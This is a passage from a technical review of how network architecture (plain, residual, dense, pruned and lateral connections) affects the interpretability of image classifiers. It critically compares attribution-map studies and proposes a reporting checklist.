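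Each attribution method's results also belong in a separate row. If the difference in energy share were +0.01 with Integrated Gradients and −0.02 with plain gradients, the claim would have to be limited to Grad-CAM maps rather than cover localisation in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit, at the same level of detail, represent missing features in the same way and use the same baseline before treating such a conflict as real. It also recommends comparing each method with a run of the same method that uses more compute, to see how much of the gap is approximation error.

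Agreement can be misleading as well. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, instead of the unit's average gradient as in Grad-CAM. A standard ResNet or DenseNet averages the last feature maps over positions and then applies a single linear layer, so all positions of a unit have the same gradient. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce identical heatmaps, and their agreement adds no evidence.

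### A reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also includes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. A comparison of differently connected networks should report at least the following:

- the prediction, the main measure and the smallest difference that matters, all fixed before scoring
- how the networks match and where they don't
- the score of every training run, and what varied between runs
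- the layer, the grid size, the rule for negative values and the output that the maps explain
- each attribution method's baseline and its result on the weight-randomisation test for both designs
- how the researchers chose the images, with the scores of dummy maps and untrained networks on them
- each measure's agreement across images, separately for each design
- differences with confidence intervals that treat training runs as the unit
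- every test, including those that found nothing, and the correction for multiple testing

### Looking at randomly drawn maps

Scores can miss a fault that nobody thought to measure. Fresz and colleagues found one by eye in B-cos networks, whose design produces attribution maps directly. These networks did well on precision, but their maps tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image. Fresz and colleagues suggest that the networks use the image's edge as a substitute for bias terms, which they lack.

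To look for such faults, a program should draw images at random, show both networks' maps of the same images on the same colour scale, and hide which network produced which map. Thirty images are a reasonable number, because if a fault affects one map in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. If someone notices a bright corner, they should then compute the share of attribution in that corner for both designs, using images nobody has looked at yet.

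## What comparisons of differently connected networks have found

Published studies differ on which pattern of connections makes a network easiest to interpret. For example, some find ResNet-50 more interpretable than VGG-16, while others find it less interpretable. Most of the networks compared also differ in depth, normalisation or accuracy, and several studies use only one trained copy of each design.

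### Plain and residual networks

For *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, researchers in Dresden trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer residual network with larger filters and a different kind of normalisation. They then picked three subsets on which accuracy covered a wide range and took ten checkpoints from each training run. They scored all 90 with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which splits a layer's activations into recurring patterns, called concepts, and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction.

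VGG16 had the sparsest Grad-CAM maps and ConvNeXt the least sparse. VGG16's finer final grid could partly explain why its maps were the sparsest, but resolution can't explain why ResNet50's maps were sparser than ConvNeXt's, since those two networks have final grids of the same size.

CRAFT's explanations were less faithful for VGG16 than for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt on two tests. In the first, the researchers removed the most important concepts and measured how much the prediction changed. In the second, they retrained without those concepts. On both tests, scores for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt rose with accuracy, while VGG16's stayed low. A third faithfulness score, the only one they computed for Grad-CAM, had no consistent relationship with accuracy, so the finding about VGG16 concerns CRAFT's concepts, not heatmaps in general.

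Some of the researchers' conclusions contradict their own measurements. They conclude that ResNet50 and ConvNeXt did better than VGG16 on the weight-randomisation test and improved during training. But CRAFT's results on this test got worse as those two networks became more accurate, and ResNet50, like VGG16, did worse than ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM's values were close to zero for every network, so the researchers consider the test unsuitable for Grad-CAM. They also state that explanations became less sensitive to small changes in the image during training, but Grad-CAM maps became more sensitive, much more so for VGG16 and ResNet50.

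The 90 checkpoints also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from nine training runs, three per architecture. The ten checkpoints from each run are points on one training curve, so they don't count as ten independent tests. Even if all three VGG16 runs scored lower than all three ResNet50 runs on some measure, a two-sided rank test would give $p = 0.1$, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three are that extreme.

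Hesse and colleagues got the opposite result on faithfulness, since their single-deletion score was higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. These two networks differ in more than skip connections. VGG-16 has fewer layers, has no batch normalisation and is less accurate (71.6% against 76.1% on ImageNet). Hesse and colleagues tested some of these differences separately:

| Change | ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning | Effect on the single-deletion score |
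|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers | 69.8%, 76.1%, 77.4%, 78.3% | Falls with depth |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | 76.1% to 78.5% | Falls for almost all attribution methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 76.1% to 75.8% | Rises for all methods tested |
| The same network also without bias terms | 75.8% to 73.5% | Rises further for almost all methods |

Making VGG networks deeper also lowered the score, and removing their batch normalisation and bias terms mostly raised it. VGG-16 would therefore probably score higher than ResNet-50 even if skip connections had no effect.

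Removing batch normalisation is the best-controlled change in the table, since accuracy fell by only 0.3 points and the wiring stayed the same. Batch normalisation also lowered interpretability on other measures in earlier sections, reducing the number of concept detectors in AlexNet and making VGG-13's units less clear. The evidence that normalisation affects interpretability is therefore stronger than the evidence that skip connections do. It isn't conclusive, because Hesse and colleagues used one pretrained network per variant, and the ResNet without batch normalisation also needed a different initialisation.

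Localisation favours ResNet50 again. Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi, in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, fine-tuned five networks to recognise ten kinds of object. They then compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines on 300 photographs that all five classified correctly. With $A$ for the object and $B$ for the region above a threshold on the map, they computed the Tversky index:

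$$T = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B| + \alpha\,|A\setminus B| + \beta\,|B\setminus A|}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ this is the IoU. Other weights penalise one kind of error more than the other, such as leaving part of the object unmarked or marking background. Colombo and colleagues averaged the index over the photographs and took the area under its curve over many thresholds:

| Network | $\alpha=0.8,\ \beta=0.2$ | $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.2,\ \beta=0.8$ |
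|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| VGG16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

ResNet50 outperformed VGG16 under all three weightings, though by only 0.01 in the last column. The top-ranked network changed with the weighting, from MobileNet to InceptionV3. Colombo and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as the penalty for marking background, but in their printed formula it multiplies the parts of the object that the map missed. It is therefore unclear which error each outer column penalises more, but the top-ranked network changes either way.

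ResNet50 did better on object outlines, and VGG-16 did better on the single-deletion score. These results are compatible because the outline comparison measures localisation and the deletion score measures faithfulness, which are separate properties. Both results come from one copy of each network, so they don't show how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

### Dense connections

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. They tested a normally trained version of each and a version trained on adversarially altered images. They scored eight attribution methods on four measures: the Pointing Game, the share of images whose predicted box had an IoU above 0.5, and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

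To rank the architectures, they pooled both copies and took the median over the attribution methods. ResNet-50 had the best average rank over the four measures (2.25), and GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161 tied for second (2.75). Since DenseNet-161 was the most accurate, they conclude that a more accurate architecture doesn't necessarily have better explanations.

ResNet-50's first place depends on using medians. The next table gives averages over the eight attribution methods for the ordinary copies. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted class, and the last column averages each network's ranks on the four measures.

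| Network | Accuracy | Confidence | Pointing Game | Correct boxes | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 0.78 | 84.6% | 50.9% | 0.632 | 0.073 | 1.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 0.87 | 83.4% | 50.3% | 0.611 | 0.086 | 2.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.89 | 80.1% | 46.1% | 0.727 | 0.108 | 3.25 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 45.7% | 0.780 | 0.135 | 3.25 |
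| AlexNet | 56.6% | 0.79 | 78.0% | 43.8% | 0.582 | 0.074 | 4.25 |

GoogLeNet now leads instead of ResNet-50, which ties with DenseNet-161 for third. Pooled averages that include the adversarially trained copies also put GoogLeNet first and ResNet-50 joint third. A median isn't affected by how badly the worst attribution methods do on a network, and ResNet-50's scores varied widely between methods. Whether this variation should count against ResNet-50 depends on whether one wants to know how well a typical method works or how risky it is to choose the wrong one.

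Nourelahi and colleagues also tested each of the five architectures on a different set of 2,000 photographs, all of which both copies of that architecture had classified correctly. The adversarially trained AlexNet was only 39.8% accurate, compared with 66.1% for DenseNet-161, so AlexNet's images were probably easier.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, studied where in the networks information about a class appears. For each class, they learned a switch for every unit. The training objective rewards turning units off, but also keeping the layer's activations intact and predicting the class. The units that stay on form a smaller network for that class.

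These smaller networks were more accurate on their own class than the full network, but that alone proves little, because a network built for goldfish could label any picture "goldfish". Hu and colleagues therefore made mosaics of four photographs from different classes and ran each mosaic through the smaller network for one of those classes. In every layer, they recorded the share of the most active positions that fell on the photograph of that class (the hit rate), which would be 25% by chance.

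In VGG16, the hit rate began to rise at the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet50, it peaked before the final layer. In DenseNet121, it rose gradually but stayed low. Hu and colleagues conclude that skip connections can bring class information to earlier layers, while dense connections spread it over all layers and "severely" mix it.

This reading is plausible, but it wasn't tested by adding or removing connections. The networks also differ in depth and width, and each layer in a DenseNet adds only a few new units to those it receives.

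A second measurement, the overlap between the units chosen for different classes, is harder to interpret. For most pairs of classes on ImageNet, the average overlap was 74% in VGG16, 57% in ResNet50 and 51% in DenseNet121. This looks as if DenseNet121 assigns more separate units to each class. But if every class keeps a random share $q$ of the units, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

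Keeping 85% of the units gives an overlap of 74%, and keeping 68% gives 52%. The difference between VGG16 and DenseNet121 could therefore arise just because the method switched off more units in DenseNet121.

Measures of single units don't show that dense connections particularly harm interpretability. DenseNet ranked second to ResNet in the extended Network Dissection study, and people predicted its units' responses about as well as those of the other networks. A network can spread information about each class over many layers and still have units that respond to recognisable things.

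### Pruned connections

Pruning allows a better-matched comparison because the original and pruned networks can have the same layers, the same grid and nearly the same accuracy. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) trained three copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different starting weights. In each of many rounds, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. After eight rounds, $0.8^8 = 16.8\%$ of the weights remained.

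They proposed in advance that pruning might leave interpretability unchanged, improve it by removing clutter, or reduce it by forcing the network to pack concepts more tightly. To test this, they applied Network Dissection to the last group of layers, which has 2,048 units, with an IoU cut-off of 0.05 instead of the original 0.04.

In all three copies, the number of units that matched a concept and the number of different concepts stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained. Both then began to decline gradually at about the same point as accuracy, which had dropped by one percentage point when 10% of the weights remained. Concepts such as objects and scenes were less stable than simpler ones. The results support the first possibility, that pruning changes little until it also harms accuracy.

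The number of units that match a concept can stay stable while individual units change what they respond to. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one. About 70% of those, or about 56% of the original matching units, still matched the same concept. Pruning may not have caused these changes, because repeated training from early weights could also change what units respond to. Retraining the unpruned network from the same early weights would show how much change to expect without pruning.

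Frankle and Bau removed single weights, so the number of units stayed the same and the counts are comparable. Removing whole units could have a different effect. Network Dissection also doesn't measure how difficult it is to trace what a unit does with its inputs. With a sixth of the weights left, an average unit has about a sixth as many incoming connections, which could make tracing much easier.

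The finding also applies only to units. The 2026 pruning study described earlier found weaker Grad-CAM maps after removing 95% of the connections. This is compatible with Frankle and Bau's result, because they found stable totals only at lower levels of pruning.

### Lateral connections

The lateral rule that Cohen and Gilmore added to their networks affects the saliency map in two ways, one of which has nothing to do with learning. In the Game of Life, an inactive cell becomes active if it has the right number of active neighbours, and an active cell survives under a separate condition. Cohen and Gilmore chose five neighbours for birth and three for survival, written B5/S3. They replaced the yes-or-no conditions with smooth functions $B(m)$ and $S(m)$, where $m$ is the average of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. With $z$ for the unit's ordinary output, scaled to run from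 0 to 1, the output in their convolutional network is

$$y = (1-z)\,B(m) + z\,S(m)$$

A small change in the image can alter $y$ through the learned weights, which determine $z$, or directly through $m$:

$$dy = \big(S(m)-B(m)\big)\,dz + \big((1-z)\,B'(m)+z\,S'(m)\big)\,dm$$

The second term contains no weights of that layer. In the first layer, where $m$ comes straight from the image, this term is largest near the strokes of a digit. A gradient map can therefore trace the digit even if the network doesn't rely on it.

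Cohen and Gilmore tested this by blocking the second term when they computed the gradient. In the fully connected network, the average gradient per pixel fell from $4\times10^{-2}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, so all of that network's apparent localisation came from the rule's own slope. In the convolutional network, the localisation score rose slightly, from +1.13 to +1.28, so its localisation came from the learned weights.

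Blocking the second term doesn't fully remove the rule's influence, because the factor $S(m)-B(m)$ remains in the first term. On raw digit images, this factor was 8.5 times larger on the strokes than elsewhere. The noise test is better evidence because it uses no gradients. In the convolutional network with the rule, as described earlier, noise on the digit did far more damage than noise on the background. In the plain network, noise on the background did more damage (67.0% accuracy, against 74.4% with noise on the digit). The rule therefore made the network rely more on the digit and much less on the background.

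Other lateral designs don't have the same effect. Cohen and Gilmore replaced the rule in the convolutional network with simpler operations and obtained these results on handwritten digits:

| Operation added to each layer | Accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Gradient per pixel, digit relative to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 76.4% | 3.0 times |
| B5/S3 rule | 98.6% | 91.7% | 13.5 times |
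| 95% blurred copy of the layer's input | 97.9% | 90.9% | 2.3 times |
| 95% blurred copy of the layer's output | 99.2% | 83.4% | 2.0 times |
| Published surround filter | 99.1% | 86.7% | 1.1 times |

The surround filter, which imitates how neighbouring regions influence a cell in the visual system, made the network more resistant to noise but nearly removed the gradient's concentration on the digit. Each row is an average over five seeds, except the blurred-output row, which comes from a single network.

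The advantage of B5/S3 also depends on the rest of the network. Adding an ordinary learned convolution before the first lateral layer removed the advantage. In a deeper residual network, the effect was weak on handwritten letters and digits, and Cohen and Gilmore could not score it on natural photographs without object masks.

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, use the term "lateral inhibition" for yet another design. In theirs, the units at one position compete, whereas B5/S3 uses neighbouring positions. If $a$ is a unit's activation and $s(a)$ is its share after a softmax over all units at that position, the new activation is $a(1+s(a))$. Activations of 2, 1 and 0 become about 3.33, 1.24 and 0. This increases sparsity over units by construction, at least when the activations are positive, so a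 higher sparsity score would be expected. Because the designs differ, a result about one can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Choosing between two rules by eye

Cohen and Gilmore first compared rules after only ten passes through the training data, and chose B5/S3 partly because they liked the look of its maps. They later trained fully connected networks with ten different rules and five seeds each. The ten included Day & Night, which nearly tied with B5/S3 on smoothness and compressed size but filled most of the map.

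Agreement between seeds was one of the measures that told the rules apart, but only after a comparison with untrained networks. Cohen and Gilmore correlated the activations of corresponding units in networks with different seeds:

| Rule | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| B5/S3 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Day & Night | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The networks with B5/S3 learned most of their agreement during training, whereas those with Day & Night had nearly all of theirs beforehand. Day & Night looks more consistent when only the trained networks are compared.

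B5/S3, the visual choice among the ten rules, also scored highest of them when the final classifier was applied to the first hidden layer, the test described earlier, with 57.5% accuracy. However, a layer that blends in 90% of a blurred copy of its input reached 75.9% on the same test. It was also slightly smoother than B5/S3 and more accurate overall. With stronger blurs, the maps were just increasingly soft copies of the digit.

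Looking at the maps revealed a real difference that two summary scores had missed. A localisation score might also have caught it, since a region that fills most of the map overlaps poorly with a thin digit. But Cohen and Gilmore had already formed a preference before they ran the later tests, so those tests support their choice less strongly than tests fixed beforehand would have.

### Why the rankings conflict

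Confidence is one of the better-tested reasons. Among the five ordinary networks that Nourelahi and colleagues compared, deletion area increases in the same order as confidence, from GoogLeNet (lowest) to DenseNet-161 (highest). Across their networks, average confidence and average deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.88. The insertion and deletion areas, which make up half of the measures in their ranking, therefore depend partly on something other than the heatmaps.

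The same problem may affect the Dresden study. A confident prediction can drop further when its most important concepts are removed, which could be why CRAFT's scores rose with accuracy in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. If so, this would help explain why these results conflict with the single-deletion score, which doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor. But the two studies also used different explanations, training data and ways of removing information, and neither experiment shows how much each of these causes contributed to the conflict.

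How a network is trained can matter more than how its layers are connected. In the Pointing Game, DenseNet-161 scored 80.4% and ResNet-50 scored 80.1% with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised their scores to 84.8% and 84.6% but barely changed GoogLeNet's. As a result, GoogLeNet ranked first of the five networks with ordinary training but third with adversarial training.

The best attribution method also differs between networks. Hesse and colleagues found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do best on networks with high single-deletion scores, while a version of Integrated Gradients did best on networks with low scores. They suggest that the last layer is enough to explain a simple network, but a complicated one requires a method that uses all layers. This explanation is untested, but the pattern means that using Grad-CAM alone could exaggerate the gap between two designs.

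The table separates the explanations that researchers have tested from those that remain conjecture.

| Possible reason for a difference between networks | Status |
|---|---|
| Confidence changes the deletion and insertion areas | Tested through correlations across networks |
| The training method changes localisation | Tested, with one network per architecture and method |
| Depth and batch normalisation lower the single-deletion score | Tested in ResNets and VGGs, with one trained network per variant |
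| A lateral rule shapes the gradient directly | Tested by blocking part of the gradient |
| VGG16's finer grid makes its maps sparser | Conjecture; scoring all maps on one grid would test it |
| Dense connections mix information about different classes | Conjecture; removing some of the connections would test it |
| Skip connections themselves make heatmaps more or less faithful | Conjecture; the comparisons between VGG and ResNet change too much else |

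One could settle the last question for small networks fairly simply by training several copies of ResNet-18 with and without skip connections, keeping the filters, normalisation and training data the same. Networks of this depth can still reach similar accuracy without skip connections, so a difference in the single-deletion score would be much easier to attribute to the wiring.
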